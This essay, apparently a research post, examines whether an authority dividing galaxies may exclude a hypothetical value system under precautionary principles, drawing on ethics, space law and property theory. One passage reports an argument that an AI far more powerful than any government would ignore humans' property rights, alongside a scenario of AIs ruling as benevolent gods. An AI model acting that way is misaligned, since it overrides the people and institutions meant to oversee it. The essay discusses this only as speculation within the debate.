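Hourdequin considers two ways to defend precaution's reliance on the distinction. An indirect consequentialist, who judges a rule by the results of following it, could argue that people do better on the whole if they concentrate on risks they create. Hourdequin suggests that such risks are generally easier to predict and control than natural ones. Changes that people cause also tend to be faster and less familiar, so other species have had less chance to adapt to them. A deontological defence appeals instead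 to duties that do not depend on results. People are more responsible for what they do than for what they allow. A risk that people create can also be unfair, as when a factory puts its waste next to a poor neighbourhood, whereas a child who inherits a disease is unlucky but not wronged.

Hourdequin finds problems with both defences, and they become more serious in space. The generalisations about risk come from a planet whose living things have adapted to its natural changes, and there is no such record for other galaxies. Both risks in V's case are also human ones, since people will have caused the harm whether V's holders do something abhorrent or the authority stops them and something irreplaceable dies out. The deontological defence does better, because it still matters which people cause the harm. V's holders are mainly responsible for what they do, while the authority is responsible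 for stopping them. Fairness also counts against excluding V on a 10% suspicion, at least if other groups with similar risks are free to go.

Hourdequin also thinks the distinction fits a widespread intuition that the world as we find it has some value. For the cosmos, that intuition points towards leaving it empty, so here a concern with what people do leads back to keeping things as they are. But as people change the world, it becomes harder to say what they found. Hourdequin gives the example of pulling up an exotic weed, which might be a new disturbance that needs a precautionary review, or might remove an old disturbance and allow the native plants to return. *In Defence of Bad Science and Irrational Policies*, another article on precaution, goes further and rejects any simple distinction between environmental doings and allowings. The authority would face Hourdequin's problem as soon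 as it had made its first few grants, since taking one back could count either as interference or as undoing interference.

### Whether a government can plead omission

So far we have treated the authority much like a driver on a beach road, but it may be a different kind of agent. Sunstein and the legal scholar Adrian Vermeule made this argument in *Is Capital Punishment Morally Required?* (2005), where they discussed a study suggesting that each execution in the United States prevents about eighteen murders. The finding was heavily disputed, but they asked what would follow if it were true. Opponents of the death penalty might reply that the state carries out executions, whereas it fails to prevent the extra murders.

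Sunstein and Vermeule thought that governments could not use this reply. A government has to have some policy on murder, and keeping its current package of prison sentences and other measures is as much a choice as adding the death penalty to it. In their second example, a homeowner sues a factory over air pollution and loses, so the court has given the factory a right to pollute. The government's apparent omission is "an action simply because it is an allocation of legal rights". They also imagined an absolute monarch who writes all the laws on homicide and then, when her subjects kill one another, claims a private person's freedom not to get involved.

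They added that the usual reasons for judging omissions less harshly apply to private people. Someone who harms others may show a worse character than someone who fails to help, and a duty to help everybody would leave people little freedom to live their own lives. An official who fails to act against domestic violence can't complain that enforcing the law would interfere with her liberty.

This argument fits the authority even better than it fits criminal justice, because the authority's only job is to allocate rights. It gives V a share if it watches V's ships leave and later recognises V's title to whatever they reach, and it excludes V if it watches other groups take everything and recognises their title instead. On this view, an authority that does nothing has adopted first-come acquisition as its policy and owes people a defence of it.

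The main reply is that Sunstein and Vermeule attacked the wrong distinction. *Doing, Allowing, and the State*, an article on their argument, accepts that governments are always acting but denies that they are always doing harm. Suppose a driver has swerved onto the pavement and will hit a pedestrian unless he turns the wheel. If he does nothing, he kills her, so acting and doing harm are different things. The government acts under both packages of criminal law, but it kills people under only one. Perhaps fewer people would have died if the government had chosen otherwise. The same is true of the driver who refuses to run over the man on the road to save the five swimmers, and he has not killed them.

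The article's other point is that murderers choose to murder. Somebody who trips a stranger at an airport, so that she misses her flight and a killer finds her in the lounge, has helped to cause her death but is not responsible for it. Someone who contributes to a killing in this way is responsible only in special cases, such as encouraging the killer or deliberately supplying the means. The Sudanese government supplied the means when it armed the Janjaweed militia for raids in Darfur. This view gives the same answers about V as Foot's account. An authority that lets V's holders go is not responsible for what they choose to do, but one that gives them ships might be.

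Steiker (2005), in *No, Capital Punishment is Not Morally Required*, accepted that governments have special duties but denied that this makes a murder they failed to deter equivalent to an execution. Youngjae Lee, in *Deontology, Political Morality, and the State*, agreed with Sunstein and Vermeule that governments cannot rely on the difference between acts and omissions, but thought the difference between doing and allowing survived their attack. Even so, he doubted that this second difference was enough to clear a government of responsibility. He imagined a woman in a prison camp whose guard will free five children if she shoots another prisoner. Perhaps she must refuse, but Lee found the answer much less clear if the children are her own, because she would then fail in a duty whichever she chose. An authority that had taken charge of the cosmos on everyone's behalf would be in a similar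 position towards anyone V might harm. Even if it had only let V go, the victims could object that protecting them was its job.

The reply to Sunstein and Vermeule also has a gap when applied to shares. It deals with killing and torture, which people plausibly have rights against whatever a government decides. *Doing, Allowing, and the State* concedes in a note that property may be different, because many people think governments create property rights, and leaves the matter open. If V's holders can own a galaxy only once the authority says so, refusing to recognise their claim takes nothing from them. Forcing their ships to turn round would still interfere with them, but the authority could let them travel and refuse to recognise their ownership of what they found. No account of doing and allowing can settle whether anyone can own part of the cosmos before an authority exists, because that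 is a question about ownership.

### The argument for sitting still

MacAskill and Mogensen use the distinction between doing and allowing to derive an unwelcome conclusion. They begin with how ordinary actions affect who is born. A few milliseconds can determine which of some 200 million sperm fertilises an egg, so a trip to the supermarket that slightly delays other drivers may change which child a couple has. That child will later delay other drivers too. Over the years, the trip will lead to some road deaths and prevent others. The shopper has no idea which deaths these will be, and no reason to expect the trip to lead to more than it prevents, or fewer.

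If harms and benefits counted equally, these unknown effects would cancel out in expectation. But most people who reject consequentialism think the reason not to do harm is stronger than the reason not to allow harm, and stronger than the reason to provide an equal benefit. MacAskill and Mogensen illustrate this with a pair of enchanted dice. Rolling them pays a dollar, but a below-average total saves a life and any other total kills someone. On these views nobody should roll, because the chance of saving a life does not make up for the chance of taking one. Going to the supermarket is much like rolling the dice many times, so the same reasoning implies that people should stay at home and do as little as possible.

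They treat this as a reason to doubt the premises, and they consider several ways to avoid the conclusion. One is that the trip is fair to everyone beforehand, since any given person is as likely to gain from it as to lose. They reply with the example of a self-driving ambulance that will run over a pedestrian whenever this saves more of the patients on board. Such an ambulance might make everyone in town safer, but they think most people would still object to buying it. This is the least convincing of their replies, because a town that knowingly voted for the ambulance would not obviously be doing anything wrong.

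For MacAskill and Mogensen, doing nothing means sitting motionless. They compare it with a Jain practice in which a devout person sits still until they starve, so as to harm no living thing. They assume that the way to avoid starting any harm is to stay still, though they are not certain. In a case they take from Bennett, an earthquake throws someone on top of another person, who will suffocate unless the first one gets up. Lying still in that case seems to be killing. They think such cases are unusual, and that it is up to their opponents to show otherwise.

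Cases where leaving people alone requires action may be quite common for an authority. If its machines already shoot down unlicensed ships, the people who hold value V are subject to its power, and it has to act before it can claim to leave them alone.

V also closely resembles the enchanted dice. A grant has a 10% chance of leading to something abhorrent and a 10% chance of saving something of great worth, so someone who would not roll the dice should not make the grant. But once V's holders have set off, stopping them is a roll of the same dice, with a 10% chance of preventing something abhorrent and a 10% chance of destroying something irreplaceable. The rule against rolling prohibits whichever step the authority would have to take, so it depends on circumstances, as in the bottom row of the table.

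MacAskill and Mogensen accept one way out of their argument. The argument relies on weighing a small foreseeable good, such as a bag of groceries, against enormous unforeseeable harms. It does not work against actions that aim to improve the whole long-run future, because their expected benefits are enormous too. Allocating the cosmos is such an action if any is. An authority that had good reason to think its plan would make the future better could therefore go ahead. It has no such reason with V, because the two chances are equal.

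### Three exact definitions

Computer scientists have had to define inaction precisely, because they want to penalise software agents for disturbing their surroundings more than a task requires. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give an agent this reward at each step:

r(sₜ, aₜ) − β · d(sₜ₊₁; s′ₜ₊₁)

Here r is the reward for taking action aₜ in state sₜ. The penalty d measures how far the resulting state is from a baseline state s′, and β sets how much the penalty counts. They compare three baselines:

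- Starting state: s′ₜ = s₀, the world as it was when the agent began.
- Inaction throughout: s′ₜ = sₜ⁽⁰⁾, the world as it would be by now if the agent had never done anything.
- Inaction from each step: s′ₜ = sₜ⁽ᵗ⁻¹⁾, the world as it would be if the agent had acted as it did until the last step, and then done nothing instead of its last action.

The starting state matches the policy of keeping things as they are, and inaction throughout matches making no move. None of the three definitions matches the policy of not starting harm, because they compare only states of the world, not who started what.

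Two small examples show how the baselines differ. In the first, a dish travels along a conveyor belt towards a hungry customer in a sushi restaurant. An agent whose baseline is the starting state has a reason to take the dish off the belt, because the starting state can't be restored once someone has eaten it. In the second, a vase will fall off a belt and break unless the agent removes it. An agent whose baseline is inaction throughout has a reason to save the vase, collect its reward and then put the vase back on the belt, because the vase would have broken if the agent had never acted. A baseline of inaction from each step removes that reason, because once the agent has rescued the vase, the baseline includes the rescue.

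The same feature has a less welcome effect on an allocation. Suppose there are 100 galaxies, and the authority has been holding back everyone without a grant. It has given 30 galaxies each to groups W and X, and is now considering group V. W has the fastest ships and would by now have taken every galaxy if the authority had never acted.

| Baseline | The world with which the authority compares its decision on V |
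| --- | --- |
| Starting state | Nobody owns any of the 100 galaxies |
| Inaction throughout | W has all 100 |
| Inaction from each step | W has 30, X has 30 and nobody owns the other 40 |

If the authority gives V 20 galaxies, the next stepwise baseline includes them. If evidence then emerges that V's holders are planning something abhorrent, the authority must justify taking the galaxies away, whereas a step earlier it had to justify handing them over. A refusal can become hard to reverse in the same way. If the authority turns V down and gives the remaining 40 galaxies to somebody else, the next baseline excludes V, and including V would mean taking galaxies from another group. Because each grant moves the baseline, a precautionary rule that used it would protect the authority's earlier mistakes along with its good decisions.

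This baseline cannot guide the first grant either. At the first step there are no earlier actions to include, so inaction from each step and inaction throughout give the same baseline, s₁⁽⁰⁾. The authority has to compare its first grant with a world in which it does nothing.

Comparing worlds immediately after a decision also misses delayed effects, such as a vase that breaks some time after an agent puts it on a conveyor belt. Krakovna and colleagues therefore let both the actual world and the baseline run on with the agent idle, and compare what happens. An authority would have to do this over millions of years, since hardly anything changes on the day it grants V a galaxy. While the authority is idle, nobody holds the other groups back, so W's ships set out for whatever remains unowned. The comparison then depends on who is fastest, even if it starts from the authority's own careful grants.

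## First claims and common ownership when nobody decides

If the authority never acts, W's fast ships take everything. Writing for Forethought, MacAskill calls a similar outcome "seizers keepers", in which whichever country or company first grabs resources in space holds onto them indefinitely. He thinks this is reasonably likely to happen but very unlikely to be the best way of sharing them out. Governments may have little time to prevent it, because he expects perhaps a few years between people realising that widespread settlement is near and the settlement itself.

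First-come acquisition favors some claimants over others, because who gets there first isn't random. It still has some appeal as a default, since it doesn't require a committee and nobody has to judge whether V's values are good enough.

### Who would win a race

Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, used economic theory to model settlers racing outwards from a common origin. A "seed" lands at a star, builds up resources there and launches more seeds. Whoever lands first keeps the star, since Hanson doubts that anybody could enforce property rights against craft moving at a large fraction of the speed of light. At the front, where every star is still free, the number of new colonies that each colony founds is

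G = N / A

Here N is the number of seeds a colony launches, and A is the number it must launch for one to survive the journey. Faster seeds take more resources, so a colony can launch fewer of them. If G were 2 at the front, settlers there could fly a little faster, or leave a little sooner, and still multiply. Eventually some would, and their descendants would become the new front. This continues until G falls to 1. If a colony at the front then launches a million seeds, on average only one will survive.

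This outcome can arise without anyone wanting it, because settlers who stay to build something lasting fall behind, and everyone at the front descends from people who moved on. In *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, Hanson (2008) compares the process to a wildfire that burns the kindling but leaves the thick trunks mostly untouched. The model is less bleak than its title suggests, because settlers at the front ignore anything slow to yield a return and would leave a great deal for slower groups. It also depends on settlers failing to cooperate. Hanson writes that our descendants' behaviour will depend on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial era.

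Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, doubts that a race would waste much. If probes fly straight to distant galaxies, there are few generations of settlers, so the selection Hanson describes has little time to act. The probes would also use very little fuel compared with the resources they can reach. The main exception is a contest between groups already at the practical speed limit, who might launch enormous numbers of extra probes, each with a small chance of winning. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) treats the size of the waste as unclear.

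Sandberg's other results matter more for V. If two groups start from the same place at the same time and can see each other's plans, the richer one gets everything, because it can send the same probes to the same targets with more energy. To gain anything, the poorer group needs surprise or a rival that makes mistakes. In one example, a group with 80% of a solar system's resources reaches a target 200 light years away in 240 years by heading straight for it. Its poorer rival would take 361 years by the same route, but only 214 if it first gathers resources nearby. The richer group could have won by doing the same.

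Setting off first is not much of an advantage either. Over a billion light years, travelling faster by about a billionth of the speed of light makes up for leaving a year later, so V's holders could leave early and still find every galaxy occupied when they arrived. Letting events take their course would therefore favour whoever was richest when the technology matured, and any injustice in how they became rich would carry over into how the galaxies were divided.

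### What the law settles

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 seems to forbid this. Under Article II, in the text published by the United Nations Office for Outer Space Affairs, outer space "is not subject to national appropriation" by claim of sovereignty, use, occupation or any other means. Article I allows all states to explore and use space on an equal basis.

Article II of the Outer Space Treaty mentions only nations, so lawyers have argued about whether a company or a person could own part of the Moon. Article VI makes each state responsible for what its companies do in space, so a state that recognised a company's title to an asteroid would arguably be appropriating it indirectly.

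The Moon Agreement, which the UN General Assembly adopted in 1979, goes further by declaring the Moon and its natural resources "the common heritage of mankind". Article 11, which contains this declaration, also bars states, companies and individuals from owning those resources while they are still in place, and commits the parties to creating an international regime once mining is about to become feasible. Common Wealth's *Star Wars* points out that a common heritage allows countries with no space programme to make claims for redistribution.

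Few countries have accepted these terms. According to Space Hubs Africa's *International Collaboration*, the agreement came into force only in July 1984, after Austria became the fifth country to ratify it. The biggest space powers have stayed out, and Saudi Arabia gave notice in January 2023 that it would leave a year later. Colombia is a party, but it declared that part of the geostationary orbit, where satellites keep pace with the Earth's rotation, belongs to it. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Agreement governing the activities of States on the moon* records this declaration from March 2024. The agreement also covers only the solar system, so it would not apply to other stars and galaxies even if every country joined.

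Some countries have passed their own space mining laws. A 2015 United States law lets American citizens own and sell resources they extract from asteroids, while disclaiming sovereignty over the asteroids themselves. Luxembourg and the United Arab Emirates have also passed such laws, according to 80,000 Hours' *Space governance*. Signatories of the Artemis Accords, a set of non-binding principles that NASA launched in 2020, similarly affirm that extracting resources "does not inherently constitute national appropriation", as quoted in Astralytical's *The Rise of the Artemis Accords, The Decline of the Moon Treaty*. Oman became the 61st country to sign in January 2026, according to *Oman signed the Artemis Accords* (2026).

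People who defend these laws often compare mining to fishing, since a crew can own its catch without owning the sea. The comparison works for a few tonnes of lunar soil, but less well for a company that dismantles an entire asteroid or one that surrounds a star and collects all its light. The latter would have nearly all the benefits of owning the star without claiming to own it. The word "inherently" leaves open the possibility that extraction on a large enough scale counts as appropriation, but nobody has said what that scale is. Aganaba observes in *Deriving Meaning Through Treaty Interpretation* that it is also an open question whether anyone could legally enforce a sale of space resources.

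The first miners may influence how the Outer Space Treaty is interpreted, because what the parties to a treaty do later, their "subsequent practice", can be evidence of what it means. The legal chapter *Space Mining* discusses this kind of evidence and cites NASA's offer to buy lunar samples, which was meant to set a precedent. A country that dislikes the result can leave the treaty on a year's notice.

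The law only partly settles V's case. Nobody has legal title to any galaxy, so an authority that denied V a galaxy would not be taking away property. Article I protects states' free access to space, but V's holders may not have a state.

### Whether today's property would last

Some people expect existing property to determine who gets what. On this view, shares in a leading AI company could one day be exchanged for galaxies, because economic growth would be enormous and the shareholders would still own their shares. *On Owning Galaxies* (2026) argues that this view shows a lack of imagination. Property rights are entries in government databases, and they hold only as long as somebody powerful enforces them. The Aztecs had a lot of gold, and the Spanish took it. An AI far more powerful than any government would have no more reason to honour a share certificate than the Spanish had to leave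 the gold alone. Several such AIs might respect one another's property, but the essay argues that they probably wouldn't extend this to humans.

A reply under the essay, apparently by the blogger Scott Alexander, argues that property could survive, as one possibility among many. If AI systems keep doing roughly what their developers specify, including obeying the law, governments, companies and money could survive the transition intact. The people in charge would be rich and have little wish to change the system, and nobody else would have time to. Another possibility is that AIs rule as benevolent gods and gradually even out inequalities. *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* raises this idea without much optimism, since companies would have to tell their AIs to use their own moral judgement.

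The Aztec comparison proves less than it seems to. Most rich people today couldn't defend their houses against an army, but they keep them because the army answers to a government that protects property. So the dispute is about whether the most powerful AIs will answer to anyone. Even if they do, a government that enforces property rights can also change them. *Dos Capital* makes this point about writers who assume that people will own galaxies but also call for heavy taxes on wealth. Existing property is a weak candidate for a neutral default because it doesn't include anything in other galaxies, and because somebody has to keep choosing to enforce it.

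### Who owned the cosmos beforehand

Refusing V a share harms V's holders only if it leaves them worse off than they were entitled to be, and what they were entitled to depends on who owned the cosmos before anyone claimed it. Philosophers have debated the same question about land for centuries. Their theories extend fairly naturally to dividing galaxies among value systems, though they were not meant for that.

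In his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), John Locke held that God gave the world to people in common. A person could still come to own part of it by working on it, without asking everyone else's permission, provided there was "enough, and as good, left in common for others". This condition is known as Locke's proviso. Someone who drinks from a river takes nothing from the next drinker, because there is plenty of water left. Likewise, W's holders take nothing from V's holders by claiming one galaxy out of billions, but they would violate the proviso by claiming the last one. An authority that forbids V's holders to settle while there are galaxies to spare takes away a liberty that everyone else has.

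Robert Nozick noticed a difficulty with Locke's proviso, which requires anyone who claims a resource to leave enough and as good for others, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Suppose Z finds nothing left to claim. Then Y, who took the last piece, broke the proviso. The person before Y also broke it, by leaving Y with nothing Y was allowed to take, and so on back to the first claim. In a finite cosmos, a strict proviso would therefore forbid anyone to own anything.

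Nozick therefore used a weaker version. People may claim something unowned as long as this leaves nobody worse off than if it had stayed unowned and open to all. A man may not claim the only waterhole in a desert and charge whatever he likes. But Nozick thought most private property would meet this condition, since it makes an economy so productive that even people without land gain. He admitted that the choice of baseline needed more investigation than he gave it. He also asked whether a private astronaut who clears a plot on Mars would own the plot, the planet or the whole uninhabited universe.

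On Nozick's test, W's holders could probably take every galaxy without wronging V's holders. If the galaxies had stayed unowned, W's holders would still have reached and used most of them first, leaving little for V's holders. Cheap energy or new medicines from space might make up for that loss, but it is hard to measure how much would be enough. If V's holders want to protect something that needs a galaxy to itself, they may regard no amount of medicine as compensation.

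An authority that forbids only V to go would be harder to justify. Nozick allowed people to prohibit dangerous activities, provided they compensate anyone the ban puts at a disadvantage, such as an epileptic who may not drive. On this view, the authority could stop V because of the 10% risk of something abhorrent, but it would have to compensate V's holders. Most precautionary principles don't require the people who want protection to compensate those they restrict.

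G. A. Cohen, who also defended conservatism about value, attacked Nozick's baseline in *Self-Ownership, Freedom, and Equality* (1995). He imagined two people, A and B, who both live off the same unowned land. A claims all of it and hires B, who ends up no worse off than before, while A does much better. Nozick's test permits this because it compares B's position only with what it would be if the land had stayed unowned. But the test would also have permitted B to claim the land, so A gets the better deal only by having moved first.

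Invented figures show how much this matters for V. Suppose that if the galaxies stay unowned, W gets benefits worth 50 galaxies, V gets benefits worth 2, and the rest goes to waste. If W claims everything and manages it well, W gets 97 and V gets 3. If V claims everything, V gets 49 and W gets 51. Both outcomes pass Nozick's test because nobody does worse than if the galaxies had stayed unowned, but V gets about sixteen times as much when V is the one claiming them.

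Cohen's larger point was that Nozick had simply assumed that the world starts out unowned. It could equally belong to everybody jointly from the start, so that nobody may use any of it without the others' consent. W would then need V's agreement before taking anything, and V could demand far more than 3. But V would need W's agreement too. If the authority kept everyone at home, it would take nothing from V's holders, because they never had a right to leave without permission. Joint ownership therefore makes an empty cosmos the default, which is what people who want a cosmic nature reserve would choose. Cohen didn't think joint ownership was an attractive way to live, arguing that people who need everyone's permission to use anything have little real control over their own lives.

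Left-libertarians agree with Nozick that people own themselves, but they start from equal shares of everything else and deny that the first arrival can take it all. Michael Otsuka, in *Libertarianism without Inequality* (2003), allows a person to claim unowned resources only if enough is left for everyone else to acquire an equally good share. Hillel Steiner, in *An Essay on Rights* (1994), would have anyone who takes more than an equal share pay the others for the excess. If V's holders are 5% of everyone with a claim to 100 galaxies, excluding V takes 5 galaxies, or their value, from them.

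On the equal-shares view, people are owed a share because they are people, whether or not anyone else likes their values. But owning a galaxy would not entitle them to torture the people in it, who would own themselves. Supporters of the view also have to decide who counts. In the discussion under *Contra AI 2040 on Permanent Inequality*, one reader objects that people could copy themselves to collect more shares. Any proposal to give everyone a claim would have to address that.

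The table shows what V's holders lose under each starting point.

| Who owned the cosmos beforehand | W takes every galaxy first | An authority forbids only V to settle | Everyone has to stay at home |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone in common, open to claims (Locke) | The chance to claim as good a share | A liberty that others keep | A liberty that everyone loses |
| Nobody (Nozick) | Nothing, if they end up no worse off than in an unowned cosmos | A liberty, for which the authority owes compensation | A liberty that everyone loses |
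| Everyone jointly (Cohen's alternative) | Their veto | Their veto over the groups that go | Nothing |
| Everyone in equal shares (left-libertarians) | Their share or its value | Their share or its value | The use of their share, as for everyone |

Calling the galaxies unowned, in Nozick's sense, means that people may take them without asking anyone. This is a moral claim, and it needs as much defence as the others. Nozick's starting point seems natural, perhaps because an empty galaxy looks unowned, but a jointly owned galaxy would look the same.

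### Whether trade would undo the first division

Initial ownership would matter less if people could reach a better allocation through trade, as Goldstein and Salib argue they could in *Liberalism Forever* (2026). They want markets and democracy to govern the far future, and they distrust plans that would delay growth while humanity reflects. For space, they favour clear private titles to medium-sized bundles of resources, even if the titles go to whoever arrives first. Common ownership weakens the incentive to use resources well, and very small holdings are expensive to combine because any owner can hold out for a higher price.

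One reply to the worry that a few early claimants would own everything forever is that "initial distributions of resources need not determine final ones". Rockefeller and Carnegie had enormous early advantages in oil and steel, yet neither Standard Oil nor U.S. Steel dominates world markets today. Trade moves resources to whoever values them most. Owners who hoard a resource encourage others to invent substitutes, and a democracy can break up a company that becomes too powerful, as the United States did with Standard Oil.

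These examples don't transfer well to a cosmos that somebody already owns. Rivals to U.S. Steel could find other ore, and other materials could replace steel. If W owned every galaxy within reach, rivals would have no other source of matter and energy, and nothing can substitute for those. Breaking up W's holdings would also take a government strong enough to do it, and that government would then be deciding the allocation.

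The claim that trade moves resources to whoever values them most has a further problem, because markets measure value by what people will pay. V's holders might care about a galaxy more than anyone else does and have nothing to offer for it. Goldstein and Salib accept something close to this, writing that when bargaining becomes almost free, allocation becomes largely a question of "who starts with what".

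MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse object more specifically that if each group wants as much as possible, values every extra galaxy equally and doesn't mind waiting, then any swap of resources that helps one group hurts another, so the first division is final. Goldstein and Salib answer that groups could still gain from specialising and inventing. One civilisation might work on propulsion while another works on computing, and both would benefit because every year of delay puts more galaxies permanently out of reach.

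This shows that trade would continue, but not that it would change who owns most of the galaxies. Suppose W owns 100 galaxies and V's holders own none, but they have an invention that would raise the output of every galaxy by a fraction g. W gains from the deal as long as it pays fewer than

100 × g / (1 + g)

galaxies. For an invention that raises output by 10%, W would pay at most about 9 galaxies. To get 50, V's holders would need to double the output of everything W owns, and also drive a perfect bargain. W could invent the same thing itself, and inventions may eventually run out.

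Goldstein and Salib's argument would be much stronger if W didn't want most of its galaxies. A group content with the Milky Way might sell the rest cheaply. But a race favours groups that want as much as they can get, at least if Hanson is right about the front. Those groups are the least likely to sell.

Trade can also make a fair division less fair. *Contra AI 2040 on Permanent Inequality* gives the example of post-Soviet Russia, where ordinary people received shares in state companies and mostly sold them cheaply, and control passed to a few owners within a decade. This supports Goldstein and Salib's claim that first holdings need not be final, though they would not welcome the outcome. The essay proposes giving people shares of space that they cannot sell. This would protect V's holders from a bad bargain, but it would also deliberately make the first division permanent.

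A market also has no check on what buyers intend to do. If V's holders wanted a galaxy for something abhorrent and could afford it, somebody might sell it to them, and the beings who suffered there would have had no money to outbid them. Goldstein and Salib rely on democratic government to deal with harms to people outside a deal, and they expect most such harms to be local. Harm inside a distant galaxy would also be local, which might make it easier for everyone else to ignore.

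Distance would make all of this hard to enforce. Goldstein and Salib expect AI to make contracts much cheaper to monitor, but news still couldn't travel faster than light. Forethought's essay on nightwatchmen imagines someone on Earth who makes a deal with someone in the Andromeda galaxy, and learns two million years later that the other party has been cheating. If someone conquered a galaxy, its neighbours might not hear about it for millions of years, and might prefer not to get involved. The essay proposes that every probe should carry a "nightwatchman", a superintelligent AI powerful enough to enforce property rights and a few other rules wherever the probe lands. A market in galaxies would then depend on somebody choosing those rules before the first probe left, and Forethought concedes that this choice would be a form of lock-in.

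## The case for exclusion as the safe default

A market would sell V's holders a galaxy whatever they planned to do with it. People who find that reckless may think V should get nothing until its holders show that they would use a share safely. There are good arguments for making exclusion the default in this way. Refusing V's holders a share leaves them with everything they already have, including their homes and their way of life. It also lets the authority admit them later, whereas it may be impossible to take back a galaxy once they have settled it. And if a group wants to do something risky with a resource that everyone could have used, it seems fair that the group should bear the burden of proof.

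Nobody seems to have published this case against a particular value system. The closest is an argument against all settlers, which Peppiatt, in *The Case Against The Stars* (2026), wrote during an internship at the Center for Reducing Suffering. On this argument, people ought not to take a step now if it meets four conditions:

1. It is effectively irreversible.
2. It has a more than negligible chance of causing a catastrophe, even if nobody can estimate how bad the catastrophe would be.
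3. Nobody can reliably prevent that catastrophe under present conditions.
4. People can postpone the step without giving up comparable benefits.

Peppiatt thinks that founding self-sufficient colonies and seeding distant planets with life both meet all four conditions. Giving V a galaxy seems to meet the first three, but it is less certain to meet the fourth, because V's holders can wait without losing much only if everyone else waits too.

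### Which mistake people could correct

The claim about recalling a galaxy matters most in V's case, because the two catastrophes are equally likely. Let r be the chance that people notice a wrongful exclusion and correct it in time, and let s be the same chance for a wrongful inclusion. The chance of a catastrophe that nobody corrects is then

excluding V: 0.1 × (1 − r)

including V: 0.1 × (1 − s)

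If r is 50% and s is 10%, excluding V carries a 5% chance of catastrophe and including it carries a 9% chance. If the two catastrophes are equally bad, exclusion is safer whenever r is larger than s.

There are good reasons to think s is small. If star systems are easier to defend than to attack, V's holders could keep out anyone who came to stop them. News of what they were doing might take millions of years to arrive, and stopping them would not help the beings who had already suffered. Correcting a wrongful exclusion looks easier, since the authority only has to change its mind. But r is below 100% too. If V's holders are the last people practising some way of life, it could die out on Earth while they wait, and admitting them later would not bring it back.

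### Sachs's reversed burden of proof

In *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics* (2011), the legal scholar Noah Sachs defends the kind of rule that Sunstein attacked, and he thinks Sunstein caricatured it. Sachs's version applies only to serious threats and lets legislators decide how much risk is acceptable.

His main practical argument is about information. American law on industrial chemicals made the government prove an "unreasonable risk" before it could restrict one, so companies had good reason not to study their own products. By 2011, when the law was thirty-five years old, the government had restricted five chemicals under it, and basic toxicity data existed for only a few thousand of the 84,000 that had come onto the market. The European Union, by contrast, requires such data from anyone who makes or imports at least ten tons of a chemical.

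V's holders probably know better than anyone else what they would do with a galaxy. They would do best to say little if the authority had to prove them dangerous, but having to prove themselves safe would give them a reason to invite inspectors or run a small settlement under observation. It would also give them a reason to lie, and their lies would be harder to detect than a chemical company's, because another laboratory can repeat a toxicity test.

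Sachs would reserve the reversed burden for serious threats that the law can't deal with afterwards. Chainsaws don't need it, because people who use them know the danger and can sue if something goes wrong. V's case fits his criteria much better, because if V's holders created beings who suffered, those beings would never have agreed to the risk, and no court on Earth could help them.

Sachs also answers the charge that precaution forbids everything. Letting untrained people practise medicine would kill patients, but requiring a licence may also lead to deaths, because it limits the supply of doctors. When he wrote, 65 million Americans lived in areas without enough health professionals. All fifty states still required a licence, so legislatures had been able to choose despite the risks on both sides.

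This is a good reply to the claim that strong precaution would paralyse legislators. But the legislators still had to judge for themselves that untrained doctors were the worse danger. Sachs accepts that every default has drawbacks and argues that "some default decision rule must be chosen". He points out that laws that require proof of danger are not neutral, because they favour whatever is already on the market. By the same reasoning, laws that require proof of safety aren't neutral either. If Sachs is right, exclusion could be a sensible default for V, but choosing it would still mean deciding which mistake is worse.

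### When people are the suspected danger

The science writer Ronald Bailey, one of the critics Sachs answers, compared the reversed burden of proof to demanding that a newborn prove it will never become a serial killer. Sachs's rule requires much less than that, but the comparison fits V better than it fits a chemical, because to judge V the authority would have to predict what people will do.

*Reasonable precaution or unjust discrimination?* (Boyer-Kassem and Duchêne, 2023) collects cases in which people were excluded as a precaution. Blood services long turned away men who have sex with men, because HIV is more common among them and tests cannot detect it for about ten days after infection. Critics objected that the services asked heterosexual donors about recent changes of partner but rejected gay donors whatever they had done. During the Covid pandemic, the Baltic states let one another's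 residents travel freely but required people arriving from other European countries to isolate for 14 days.

The other two cases concern security. In 2016 Nicolas Sarkozy, a former French president, cited the precautionary principle when he proposed detaining a few hundred people from the "S" file, a list of people the intelligence services suspect of threatening the state. The justice minister rejected the idea, partly because it would undermine the presumption of innocence. In the other case, a Jewish employer in France advertised a job closed to people of Maghrebi (North African) origin "out of precaution". He cited a French-Algerian jihadist who had killed seven people, three of them children at a Jewish school. A court fined the employer €5,000 for discrimination.

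Boyer-Kassem and Duchêne use Sarkozy's proposal to contrast precaution with the presumption of innocence. Precaution is meant to limit false negatives (dangerous people whom the state treats as safe), even if more innocent people end up in custody, while the presumption of innocence is meant to limit false positives (harmless people whom the state treats as dangerous), even if more guilty people go free. They add that the presumption of innocence is like a precautionary principle in reverse, since it guards against the harm of treating an innocent person unfairly. They don't say which should take priority, but they offer a formal model for people who rank the two harms differently.

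Suppose 100 value systems are candidates for shares of the future, each with the same odds as V of leading to good or bad outcomes. Ten would lead to something abhorrent, ten would protect something of great worth, and 80 would be harmless.

| Rule | Abhorrent uses allowed | Things of great worth lost | Harmless value systems kept out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exclude unless proved safe | 0 | 9 | 70 |
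| Exclude on reasonable suspicion | 2 | 3 | 20 |
| Exclude only if proved dangerous | 8 | 0 | 1 |

Counting both kinds of catastrophe, strict exclusion leads to 9, reasonable suspicion to 5 and the presumption of innocence to 8. Strict exclusion does worst because hardly anyone can prove that they are safe. If people later correct half of the wrongful exclusions and a tenth of the wrongful inclusions, the totals fall to 4.5, 3.3 and 7.2. Strict exclusion then does better than the presumption of innocence, though reasonable suspicion still does best. Other figures would give other results, but supporters of exclusion need to explain both how good the test would be and how easily people could correct its mistakes.

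Boyer-Kassem and Duchêne give four reasons why it is troubling to apply precaution to people. It may be wrong to single out the group at all, the trait its members share may correlate with the harm without causing it, they may not be responsible for having the trait, and the trait may be only weakly linked to the harm. The worries about cause and responsibility seem less serious for a value system than for a nationality or a sexual orientation, because values influence what people do and people can reconsider them. The worry about weak links applies in full, since there is a 90% chance that V's holders would do nothing abhorrent.

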